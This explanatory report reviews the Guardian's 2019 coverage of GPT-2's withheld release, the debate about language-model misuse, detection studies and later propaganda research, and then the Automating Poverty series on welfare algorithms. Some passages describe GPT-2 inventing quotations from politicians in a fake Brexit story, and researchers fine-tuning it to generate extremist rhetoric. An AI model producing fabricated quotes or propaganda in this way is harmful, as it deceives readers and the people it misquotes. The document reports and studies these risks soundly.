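# The Guardian's coverage of AI risk in 2019: GPT-2, welfare algorithms and Human Compatible

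## OpenAI withholds GPT-2 and the Guardian tests it, February 2019

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper read online around the world. In 2019 its Sunday sister paper, the Observer, published its articles on the same website. That year the Guardian covered three different dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). In February it covered misuse, where people use a capable tool for bad purposes such as fake news. In October its series Automating Poverty documented algorithmic harm, the harm that automated systems already in use do to people, such as wrongly stopping a welfare benefit. That month it also covered *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about loss of control, the possibility that people will build machines more capable than themselves and then be unable to direct or stop them.

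The misuse story began on 14 February with a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. During training, it predicts each word in a huge body of writing from the words before it. Each poor prediction leads to a small adjustment of its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. To write, the trained program takes some opening words, known as a prompt, and calculates a probability for every word that might follow. It picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The prompt therefore sets the subject and the style. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so the program can produce a made-up quotation in a politician's usual manner as readily as a real one.

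### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI, then a non-profit research company in San Francisco, named its new language model GPT-2 (the Guardian at first wrote "GPT2"). According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of decent quality, the researchers used only links posted on the discussion site Reddit that had a score of at least three from other users.

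GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate a little, though nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks. OpenAI's explanation was that the varied pages in its training data contain many examples of people doing them, and a program that learns to predict such text well picks up some of the skill. The company also reported records on several standard tests of word prediction. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a program can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 got 63 per cent right, compared with a previous record of 59 per cent and a human score of over 95. On a set of Wikipedia text, it reduced the best perplexity score from 39 to 18. Perplexity measures uncertainty, so lower is better, and a score of 18 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 18 equally likely words. OpenAI conceded that GPT-2's scores on tasks such as translation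 and summarising were "far from state-of-the-art".

OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. A good sample usually took a few tries. On subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, about half the attempts were reasonable. On technical or obscure subjects, the results could be poor. OpenAI said in a footnote that the researchers had picked the announcement's samples by hand.

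OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller model, with 117 million parameters, about a thirteenth of the full number. It withheld the full model's parameters, the training data and the training code because, it said, it was concerned that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The uses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, spam and phishing. It compared such text to deepfakes, convincing fake media made with machine learning, which were then mostly videos. OpenAI argued that people would have to become more sceptical of text, as they already had to be of images.

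OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to build the same thing. Holding the model back would limit who could do so at first and allow time for discussion, which OpenAI promised to resume in six months. OpenAI began using the term "staged release", for publishing a model in successively larger versions with time between them to look for misuse, only in May, when it released the next size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the February decision as the start of that process. The February post gave no timetable for larger versions, so "not releasing the trained model" was a fair account of the news that day.

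### What Hern tried

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, as The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* explained. That is why so many reports came out together on 14 February. The Guardian's report, *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators* (February 2019), was by Alex Hern, a technology journalist on the paper. OpenAI had let Hern try the model, and his report describes the test, with an accompanying video.

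One prompt was the opening sentence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the clocks strike thirteen on a cold April day. Business Insider India's *An Elon Musk-backed AI firm is keeping a text generating tool* (2019) reproduced GPT-2's continuation. The narrator is driving to a new job in Seattle, imagines the world a hundred years on, and then recalls having been a teacher in a poor part of rural China in 2045. The grammar is sound and the faintly futuristic mood is about right. The chronology is muddled and Orwell's clocks are gone by the second sentence, though that hardly matters in a novel.

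It matters much more in a news story, which is what Hern's Brexit prompt produced. GPT-2 made up quotations from Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the Labour party, and from a spokesman for Theresa May, then prime minister. The spokesman was quoted as saying that May wanted to leave the European Union "as quickly as is possible", under a mandate "confirmed in the Queen's speech last week". The most recent Queen's speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for a new session of parliament, had actually taken place in June 2017. Anyone who follows Westminster would catch the mistake, but the sentence sounds as stiff and evasive as a real Downing Street briefing, and a reader skimming the story could easily miss it.

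The retellings differ on how much Hern typed to get this. Business Insider India described the prompt as a single headline, while BetaNews' *Fake news* described it as a news story. The result would be more impressive if he typed only a headline, because several paragraphs of real news copy would have given the model names, a tone and a political situation to continue from.

Hern also gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of his own report on the program and had it continue the story. The announcement was newer than anything in GPT-2's training data, so any details it added about the announcement beyond the prompt could only be guesses.

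The Brexit passage should be discounted somewhat as evidence of GPT-2's general ability, because Brexit was one of the three subjects OpenAI had named as favourable, and even there about half the attempts failed. The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Harry Cockburn, 2019) noted that OpenAI's own showpiece, a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, had reportedly taken ten attempts. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* passed on another successful example from Bloomberg, in which GPT-2 turned two sentences about the theft of a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati into a seven-paragraph story with fabricated quotations from government officials.

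For judging the risk of misuse, however, the best attempts matter more than the average one, because a propagandist can discard nine drafts and post the tenth, much as OpenAI did with its unicorn story. OpenAI specifically feared deception "at scale", though, and if a person must read everything the model writes, using it saves less over hiring that person to write. Hern's test could show that GPT-2 was capable of a plausible fake, but a few prompts could not establish the cost of producing thousands.

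Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director, stressed the model's size to Hern and described how Reddit users' votes had selected its training text. Explaining the decision to withhold it, Jack Clark, the head of policy, told Hern that when developers can't foresee all of a model's abilities, "you have to prod it to see what it can do", and that plenty of people outside OpenAI would be better than its staff at thinking up malicious uses. OpenAI had tried one such use itself, making a version of GPT-2 that could generate endless positive or negative product reviews. It told the Guardian that it aimed to show people what might be commonplace in a year or two. Elsewhere that week, Clark sounded calmer than many of the headlines. The Week quoted him as "not sounding the alarm" yet, though he thought that two or three more years of progress might change that.

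### Checking the report against OpenAI's post

Hern opened by stating that GPT-2's creators were "not releasing their research" publicly. Taken literally, that is wrong, because OpenAI released the paper describing the research the same day, along with the small model. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported this correctly four days later in Walker (2019), *AI research firm holds back on release of text generator*. Later in his article, in a passage that The Week quoted, Hern wrote more precisely that OpenAI was "breaking from its normal practice of releasing the full research". The word "full" makes that sentence defensible. The distinction matters in practice because a well-funded laboratory could use the paper to start building its own GPT-2, as OpenAI expected some to do, while an ordinary spammer still lacked the finished model, ready to run.

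The Guardian reported that GPT-2 was trained on about 10 million articles, while OpenAI's figure was 8 million web pages. The difference in number is unimportant, but "articles" suggests journalism. TechRadar's *AI news writing system deemed too dangerous to release* made the error worse by describing the data as roughly 10 million "news articles". The researchers had in fact collected pages that Reddit users linked to and liked, and OpenAI noted that people might have liked a page for being funny as much as for being informative. A reader who believed that GPT-2 had studied only news might attribute its convincing Brexit story to specialised training. It was a general program that could also write news, which is more remarkable and also more worrying for anyone concerned about misuse.

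It is harder to judge Hern's description of OpenAI as backed by Elon Musk, which nearly everyone else also used, several of them in the headline. Musk was a co-founder, but he had left the board a year earlier. In *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, Huddleston (2018) reported for Fortune that the reason was potential conflicts with his work at Tesla. Musk kept some ties to OpenAI. ITPro's *Elon Musk steps down from OpenAI board to dodge “potential future conflict”* quoted OpenAI's statement that he would "continue to donate and advise the organisation". According to a timeline that OpenAI published years later, during its legal dispute with Musk, he was still pressing the company in December 2018 to raise billions of dollars a year.

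So "backed" was accurate in that Musk had provided some of OpenAI's money, but misleading if readers took it to mean that he had a hand in GPT-2 or in the decision to withhold it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* at least mentioned his "backseat role". Musk objected within days. On 17 February, Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019) reported that he had said on Twitter that he had not been closely involved for more than a year and had left partly over disagreements about the company's direction.

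### From fake news to the robot apocalypse

The Guardian published Hannah Jane Parkinson's column, *AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse*, on 15 February, and Will Hutton followed in the Observer on the 17th. Parkinson began with fake news, where Hern had left off, then turned to superintelligent AI, a hypothetical machine that surpasses human intelligence in all areas. She cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats such a machine as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An essay from Arrowsmith Press later quoted one of her lines about GPT-2: "This AI has the potential to absolutely devastate."

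OpenAI's announcement gave her little support for that leap. Every danger it listed involves a person who wants to deceive or harass others, using a program that does roughly what the prompt calls for. Bostrom worries about a machine that pursues its own objective against its makers' wishes. Withholding a model from the public is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it would do nothing about a machine that its own developers could not control.

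Apart from the concern about fake news, someone worried about superintelligence could reasonably find grounds in OpenAI's announcement for watching the next few models closely. GPT-2 had picked up several skills nobody had trained it for, OpenAI expected it to improve further with more data and computing power, and Clark admitted that its makers could not foresee everything it might do. But those facts are a poor reason to expect an apocalypse from GPT-2 itself, which produced an acceptable page about Brexit in only half its attempts.

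### Publishing a machine's article

The Guardian ran an article by GPT-2 in its printed newspaper but at first kept the text off its website. This was a little like OpenAI's handling of the model, since both allowed a limited showing and withheld the version that was easiest to copy.

That caution had gone by 8 September 2020, when the Guardian published online *A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?*, an opinion piece credited to GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, which had 175 billion parameters. *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020), in Press Gazette, describes how Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, worked on it with Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley. Their prompt asked for about 500 words in plain language on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI" and supplied an introduction promising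 that AI would not destroy humans. Porr generated eight essays because the quality varied, and Fontanella-Khan combined the passages she found most thought-provoking. Readers shared the result more than 46,000 times within days.

"Entire" was a stretch, because although GPT-3 produced the words, people chose the subject, the conclusion and the opening, and an editor decided which parts of eight drafts to keep. Even the Hawking warning was in the instructions. The Next Web (2020) complained that the Guardian had neither published the original essays in full nor shown what it had changed, which made it hard to tell how much of the quality came from the model and how much from the editors. Charlie Beckett, who ran a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, told Tobitt that he too would have liked to see the raw material, and found it odd that the human role was mentioned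 only at the end.

Fontanella-Khan answered that she had edited GPT-3 as she would edit any contributor. She said she could have run a single essay, but readers would have missed the range of styles, and all eight would have been too much. This was a sensible way to make a readable column, but it was less informative as a demonstration. An article by GPT-3 was interesting because it could show how well the program wrote unaided, which an editor isn't trying to show with a human columnist. The column also didn't reveal what the program "thought" about the future of humanity. Porr explained that the model had no opinion of its own and was finding the words that most often go with the prompt, and this prompt included an instruction to be reassuring.

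## Was GPT-2 too dangerous to release? Critics and later coverage

When the Guardian published Hern's tests, hardly anyone outside OpenAI and its invited reporters could repeat them. Matt Gardner, a language researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, complained on Twitter on 19 February that journalists had seen the full model while, as far as he knew, no outside researcher had. He thought OpenAI had deliberately exaggerated the story. The Next Web collected his remarks and those of other critics.

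Gardner had a point about the evidence. A specialist would have asked how often the program failed, how it compared with its rivals and how easily software could detect its output. In February, the public had only OpenAI's own claims to go on for these questions.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought the danger was exaggerated. In a post he labelled as a joke, he pointed out that every new human might also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. The joke ignores the cost of producing fake text. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), recalled the flood of fake public comments in favour of ending America's net neutrality rules. Those comments were recognisable as fake because nearly all of them followed the same format. Paying people to write thousands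 of different ones is slow and expensive, whereas GPT-2 could vary the wording for almost nothing. Zelikman also argued that a fake story only has to support its headline, so GPT-2's lapses of logic might not matter much, and he called the Guardian's Brexit samples "especially worrying". But he admitted that the governments and large companies with most to gain could build their own copy.

Critics also objected to the headlines. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives said they had never meant journalists to think that this model was known to be dangerous. They said they weren't sure it was safe and were more concerned about text generators in general. The Next Web blamed OpenAI for putting a new program and a debate about publishing ethics into the same email, and blamed reporters for headlines that were cruder than their articles. Slate singled out the headline of Parkinson's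 Guardian column, which mentioned a "robot apocalypse". Hern's headline was better, since "may be too dangerous" at least kept OpenAI's doubt.

OpenAI replied that the decision was an experiment in publication norms, the shared customs about what researchers publish and when. Some researchers, including David Bau of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supported its caution. OpenAI's defence doesn't depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous. Zelikman called the case a "good toy example", and thought researchers should practise on a model with modest consequences before they had to decide about one with worse consequences. But the idea of a practice run didn't fit headlines about danger, which were mostly what the public saw.

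### Poole, Schwartz and Naughton

The Guardian and the Observer went on to publish calmer pieces. In *The rise of robot authors* (March 2019), the writer Steven Poole considered what GPT-2 meant for fiction and judged from its continuation of Orwell that novelists didn't have much to fear yet. He was harsher about programs that write news, which he called "giant automated plagiarism machines" that mash together human reporters' work and hide their labour. "Plagiarism" would overstate what GPT-2 does, since OpenAI had found word-for-word copying to be rare in its output, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019). Poole's complaint about labour is harder to dismiss, because people wrote the 8 million web pages that GPT-2 learned from.

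Oscar Schwartz's July 2019 article, *Could “Fake Text” Be the Next Global Political Threat?*, came closest to examining the misuse question properly. It began with a Reddit thread about cooking egg whites without a frying pan. One commenter was incredulous, another promised to try it, and a third offered to look up the scientific literature. All of them were bots running on GPT-2, in a forum set up for such bots. Because people don't check whether small talk is real, the thread illustrates the risk better than a fake front page would.

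The people Schwartz interviewed largely disagreed about what followed from this. Jack Clark of OpenAI worried about impersonation, since a program could learn to imitate anyone who had written a lot online. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor who studies propaganda, answered that the most damaging fake news comes from political extremists and trolls and works by stirring up "deep-seated hatred" over subjects such as immigration or election fraud. In his view, false text was already plentiful. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), his institute at Harvard, repeated his conclusion that generating it at scale was unlikely to affect most disinformation.

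Zachary Lipton, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, went further and accused OpenAI of using public fear to promote its work. He ranked language models last on his list of harmful uses of AI, below recommendation systems and automated decisions that disadvantage people by race. The Guardian's welfare investigation that October gave his ranking some support. Yejin Choi of the University of Washington, who had helped build a detector for machine-written news, took the threat seriously but thought detection was fairly easy because generated text has a statistical signature. Britt Paris, of the research institute Data & Society, objected to treating fake news as a technical problem for detectors to solve, because people already make and spread plenty of it with simple tools.

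Clark and Benkler were partly arguing about different things. Benkler was discussing what makes a lie politically damaging, while Clark was discussing how much it costs to produce one. Both could be right if cheap text made propagandists more productive without making the public easier to persuade, and later experiments loosely support that possibility.

John Naughton (2019), in *AI is making literary leaps*, suspected that the fear of GPT-2 was overdone. His column went online on 2 November and, according to his blog, ran in the Observer the next day. He still found OpenAI's caution reasonable after a decade in which technology companies had released powerful algorithms with little thought for the consequences. He also saw the critics' point that other scientists can't check a result without the model and the data. He concluded that the field needed agreed rules for publication, and that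 ethics and the law were both lagging behind.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, three days after the column appeared. No Guardian news report of that release has surfaced. If the paper did not cover it, readers who learned from it in February that the program might be too dangerous to release did not learn from it in November that anyone could now download it.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

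OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 model in February, a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* lists the February model at 124 million parameters, correcting the figure of 117 million in the original announcement.

To look for misuse, the researchers sorted possible offenders by skill and monitored public forums where disinformation and hate campaigns usually organise. They found discussion of misusing GPT-2 and a small number of explicit plans, but no one sharing working code for it. Most of the people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed it to media attention after the February announcement. Publicity about the model's dangers therefore seems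 to have prompted much of the interest in misusing it, though OpenAI found no sign that this interest led to actual misuse.

The researchers acknowledged that OpenAI's view was limited. A capable intelligence service doesn't discuss its plans on an open forum, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Their finding is therefore good evidence that there was no wave of amateur abuse in 2019, but very weak evidence against careful professional use.

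Tests by outside partners gave more reason for concern. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2, or trained it further, on four collections of extremist writing: right-wing, Islamist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. When prompted with a phrase about the greatest danger facing the world, each version continued in the vocabulary of its source texts and mostly kept to their ideology. One right-wing version produced a few lines denouncing imperialism and Christianity before it returned to attacking Islam. As far as anyone knew, no extremist group had fine-tuned GPT-2 this way, but the team had needed only a modest collection of texts.

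Laboratory tests supported Choi's optimism about detection. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time. A simpler one managed 93 per cent when GPT-2 chose each word from the 40 most likely, but only 74 per cent when it chose from its whole vocabulary, so a forger could make detection harder by changing a setting. The tests also used equal numbers of human and machine texts, which makes a detector look more reliable than it would be where fakes are rare. Suppose that one in a hundred posts on a real website is machine-written and the detector misjudges 5 per cent of each kind. In 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 human-written posts, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI's researchers therefore expected platforms to keep relying on other clues, such as how fast an account posts and which other accounts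 share its internet address.

Other people's copies of GPT-2 weakened the case for withholding it. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built his own version but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. Two graduate students at Brown University published theirs in August. Mitchell reported that they had trained it with research credits for Google's cloud computers, which suggests a determined student could afford to do the same. One of the pair, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it stopped copying, because such models are the best tools for detecting their own output.

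Opinion on the staged release stayed divided. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that it had not been very useful for something so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute had released its own news generator in stages, applauded the intention but questioned "all the fanfare". Huyen's guess about a precedent was sound. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that some researchers still recommended staged release four years later. It also describes a case where the method failed. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and someone leaked the model itself twelve days later.

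### Did readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Miles McCain tested the central claim of the February warning, that people would mistake GPT-2's made-up text for news. They described their first experiment in *Not Your Father’s Bots*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*. They gave the version of GPT-2 then publicly available the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on the seizure of a North Korean ship, had it write 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. They then showed each of 500 people the original opening, followed by either one of those three continuations or the rest of the real article.

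Of those who read the real article, 83 per cent found it credible, compared with 58 to 72 per cent for the machine-written versions. About a quarter of those who read the original said they would share it on social media, and about the same proportion said so of the least credible fake. These numbers are alarming, but every reader began with two paragraphs of real New York Times reporting, which must account for some of the trust. Kreps and McCain chose this design deliberately because they expected a propagandist to write the opening lie and use the machine for the padding.

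A follow-up study removed human selection of the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models from the first sentence of the same report, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so withholding the full model once the 774-million version was public did very little to protect readers.

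In the comments, one reader pointed out that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Another, who had also read a story by the smallest of the three models, found it "very well researched". Several suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain noted that people could spot errors of fact or grammar and still conclude that a story was authentic.

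In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) reported that readers were largely unable to tell machine text from human text and that their party loyalties affected what they found credible, but that reading the stories did little to change their views on policy. This last result fits Benkler's argument rather well. Miles Brundage worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in the subject, though the result hardly justified the company's alarm.

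### Machine-written propaganda since 2019

Later models made the warning look more credible. In Stanford HAI (2024), researchers gave GPT-3 examples of existing propaganda, along with a sentence or two stating the main point of the article they wanted it to imitate. They kept three of its articles on each topic and discarded those much longer or shorter than the human ones, so that length would not skew the comparison. They concluded that foreign actors could use AI to write persuasive propaganda, though this finding came from an experiment in which researchers played the role of the propagandist.

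In 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had begun using AI in 2023. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reported that the change let the site publish far more articles on a wider range of topics, and that readers found them just as credible and persuasive as the earlier ones. This is very close to what OpenAI had feared when it wrote of deception "at scale", though the site began using AI four years after GPT-2's release and used a more capable model. The finding does not show that the campaign swung any votes.

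The early evidence on spam and fake reviews mostly concerns what the software could do. *Release Strategies* cites an experiment by Adelani and colleagues, who fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. OpenAI had released that model on the first day, so holding back the larger ones would not have prevented this. OpenAI also monitored forums and found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no progress towards doing it. The Russian case is no guide here, because a spammer can profit from only a few replies to millions of messages.

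On this record, GPT-2 itself was not too dangerous to release. OpenAI was right about where the technology was going but expected it to matter sooner than it did. The nine-month delay before the full release probably helped detection research more than it protected the public.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The episode returned to the news on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic declined to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was OpenAI's research director when he explained GPT-2 to Hern. The next day a user called surprisetalk (2026) posted Slate's old article on the forum Hacker News, where a commenter called for a compilation of such "classic OpenAI moments". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* announced the return of models "too dangerous to release", and The Economist's *Mythical monster* (2026) recalled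 that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 too dangerous but released it the same year without disaster. Both repeated the 2019 headlines' version by treating the phrase as OpenAI's own verdict, although OpenAI's announcement had been far less certain.

Anthropic's evidence about Mythos was different in kind from OpenAI's evidence about GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI had samples of prose, and whether they could do harm depended on how propagandists used them and how readers responded. Anthropic worried that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in software. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) lists the company's reported findings, which included thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old in the OpenBSD operating system, and 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser. Engineers can check such claims by running the attacks, and they can repair the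 flaws, whereas no comparable repair existed for readers who believe fake news. Anthropic restricted access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could fix their products first.

The restriction did not last long. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle" and that the routine dated from 2019. He was right that both companies got enormous publicity from holding something back and then released it within the year. But OpenAI eventually released the model itself, which people could alter and OpenAI could not recall, while Anthropic kept Fable 5 on its own service, where it can still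 refuse requests. Amodei was still defending the delay in October, and *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he put it at four months. Fable 5 came out only two months after the announcement, so he was presumably counting from before April.

The Guardian treated Anthropic's announcement more warily than it had treated OpenAI's. According to a summary on the news site AInauten, the Guardian set out Anthropic's claims in an item that April, asked whether they were the whole story and reported that some experts doubted the extent of the model's abilities. The item also pointed readers to a Guardian article about Anthropic's "bid to win the AI publicity war". The summary does not mention GPT-2, so it is not evidence that the Guardian itself compared the two announcements. RubicOnline (2026) did compare them, recalling the fuss of 2019 and choosing the Guardian's "robot apocalypse"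 headline on Parkinson's column as its favourite.

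## Automating Poverty: the investigation of welfare algorithms, October 2019

In July, Zachary Lipton put language models at the bottom of his list of harmful uses of AI, below automated decisions that disadvantage people. In October, the Guardian spent a week on such decisions in its series Automating Poverty, which examined the computer systems that governments use to pay, check and stop welfare benefits. Ed Pilkington's *Digital dystopia* (October 2019) opened the series on the 14th.

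Reporters in the US, Britain, India and Australia spent three months on the investigation, and readers' donations paid for it, according to the Guardian's index of the series. Pilkington argued that governments were replacing caseworkers' judgement with programs that few people could control or understand. Officials promised faster payments, less waste and less prejudice. But he wrote that mistakes had become "endemic" and that their victims had no obvious way to get them corrected. He borrowed the phrase "the digital poorhouse" from Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist who also reported the American part of the series.

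The series coincided with a United Nations report on the same subject. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, presented it to the General Assembly on 18 October, according to the O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019) drew on his visits to the US and Britain and on some 60 submissions from 34 countries. He found that governments often brought in digital systems alongside budget cuts, harsher penalties and more intrusive conditions, and presented all these changes as modernisation. He wanted claimants to help design the systems and always to have a real alternative to going online.

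The Guardian's account and the rapporteur's agreed closely, but they were not independent. Alston's footnotes cite the Guardian several times, and in June 2019 he and his collaborator Christiaan van Veen wrote an article for the paper about the "shadowy tech consultants" they saw taking over Britain's welfare state. Each case therefore needs to be checked separately.

### Thirty-year-old debts in Illinois

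Eubanks spent nine months on interviews and public records requests. In a later essay, *The Shakedown State* (2022), she recalled finding that the Illinois Department of Human Services was sending an average of 23,000 notices a year telling families that they had once received too much in food stamps or cash benefits. Some cases went back to 1988. Iowa sent 20,000 notices about unemployment benefits in two months of 2018.

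The process began with a search of old records for inconsistencies that might indicate an overpayment. The state then demanded the money back. "You owe what you have eaten," one recipient told the Guardian. If the family did not pay, the state could pass the debt to a private collector or to a federal programme that withholds tax refunds and disability payments. Many people could not remember the benefit, and the deadline for an appeal had long passed.

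These figures count the demands sent, but not how many were wrong. Some families may have received too much in 1988, but hardly anyone keeps payslips for 30 years, so few families would have had the records to check whether a debt was genuine. Eubanks attributed the surge partly to legal changes since 1996 that lifted time limits on collecting such debts, and partly to software that let states search much further back.

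### The "intelligence garage" and universal credit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs universal credit, a benefit that replaced several older ones and that people normally claim online. Robert Booth's *Benefits system automation could plunge claimants deeper into poverty* (October 2019) revealed that the department was spending about £8m a year on an "intelligent automation garage", where 32 programmers in Newcastle and Manchester were building software robots. Sixteen of the robots were already communicating with claimants or helping to process claims, and more than 100 were in development.

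Most of this was robotic process automation, in which a program carries out the routine steps a clerk would otherwise take, such as copying details from one system to another. The department was also testing AI that estimated how likely people were to be telling the truth about their childcare and housing costs. The department refused freedom of information requests about how it gathered data on citizens.

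Booth had little evidence that the new robots had hurt anyone. The harm he reported came from the older online system, which claimants compared to a "Kafka-like carousel" and some blamed for hunger and attempted suicide. Danny Brice, who has dyslexia and learning difficulties, found applying online a torment. Another man became homeless after flawed data caused a computer to stop his payments and staff seemed unable to overrule it.

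Booth also reported that the number of people disputing the earnings data passed from the tax office to the DWP had quadrupled between May 2017 and October 2018, to as many as 5,700 a month. Universal credit was still expanding, so a growing number of claimants may explain part of that rise.

Some of the trouble with earnings came from a rule that the computer applied as intended. Universal credit depends on what a person earned in the past calendar month. Someone paid every four weeks gets 13 pay packets a year, so two sometimes fall in the same month. That person's income then appears to have doubled, and the next benefit payment shrinks. The New Statesman, reporting on research by Human Rights Watch in 2020, described how the system misread irregular pay in this way and left some people with very little to live on.

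Simon McKinnon, the DWP's chief digital and information officer, replied in a letter to the Guardian, *Benefits of 'welfare robots' and the need for human oversight*. He wrote that "our bots don't make decisions regarding people's benefits" and that they did repetitive work so that staff could spend more time with vulnerable people. He added that machine learning meant people with straightforward claims had to supply less information.

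McKinnon's letter was a fair answer to the more sensational parts of the coverage, since a robot that copies an address does not decide who receives benefits. It was less convincing on the software that assessed whether claims were true. A program that excuses some claimants from extra questions also determines who must answer them, which can delay a payment even if a person makes the final decision. The letter did not address the complaint that staff could not overrule the computer.

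### One in three councils

Sarah Marsh's investigation of local government, *One in three councils using algorithms to make welfare decisions* (October 2019), reported that 140 of 408 councils had bought software to help with benefit claims, child protection or school places, more than double previous estimates. The sellers included the credit-rating businesses Experian and TransUnion, the outsourcing company Capita and the data-mining firm Palantir.

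The total is probably imprecise. TransUnion said that it checked benefit claims for about 70 councils, and another company, Xantura, served the same number. Together that makes 140, and the article says that "the combined figure" leaves out other algorithms that researchers at Cardiff University had found. If Marsh got the total by adding the two figures, it double-counts councils that used both companies and misses those that used only their competitors. One in three is a reasonable estimate of how common the software was, but it isn't a count of councils whose algorithms were making welfare decisions.

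The best-documented failure was in North Tyneside, in north-east England. When someone applied for housing benefit or help with council tax, TransUnion's system automatically processed data about the applicant, estimated the likelihood of fraud and assigned the claim to a risk category. High-risk claims went through extra checks, which delayed payment.

The council found that most of the claims marked high risk were lower risk, and that in most cases nobody could establish why the software had marked them. Its report concluded that there was "no reason for the payment to be withheld". The council stopped using the system in September 2019. It did not know how many people had waited.

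As with the detectors of machine-written text, a high proportion of false alarms does not by itself prove that the software was useless, because fraud is fairly rare. Its usefulness depends on whether fraud was more common among flagged claims than among the rest, and the article gives no figures for that. The lack of explanations is a more serious problem, because an official who sees only the words "high risk" does not know what to check. If the official knew that a claim was flagged over a mismatched address, they could check the address and release the money.

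TransUnion replied that the classification of risk groups was "ultimately a matter for the local authorities". It said councils also chose the extra checks and could monitor accuracy and adjust their criteria. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, said that data was used only to inform decisions, not to make them. Both statements may be true, but together they leave a claimant whose rent is late with nobody to blame, since the company supplied the score and the council supplied the procedure.

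The evidence of failure was weaker at two other councils. Hackney, in London, dropped Xantura's system for predicting child abuse because patchy data kept it from providing useful insights. Xantura's chief executive, Wajid Shafiq, replied that the company had never failed to build a reliable model and that the bigger problem was getting regular data updates. Sunderland let a £4.5m contract with Palantir lapse and said it had always intended to. The contract was meant to save money, but the council had held no review and did not know how much it had saved.

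Tom Symons of the innovation charity Nesta wrote to the paper that the article risked "throwing the baby out with the bathwater", because human officials make bad decisions too. But he wanted councils to check their systems for bias and be more open about them. David Spiegelhalter, a former president of the Royal Statistical Society, had similarly said in Marsh's article that councils should demand to know how a system reaches its conclusions about individuals and whether it helps.

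### The death of Motka Manjhi

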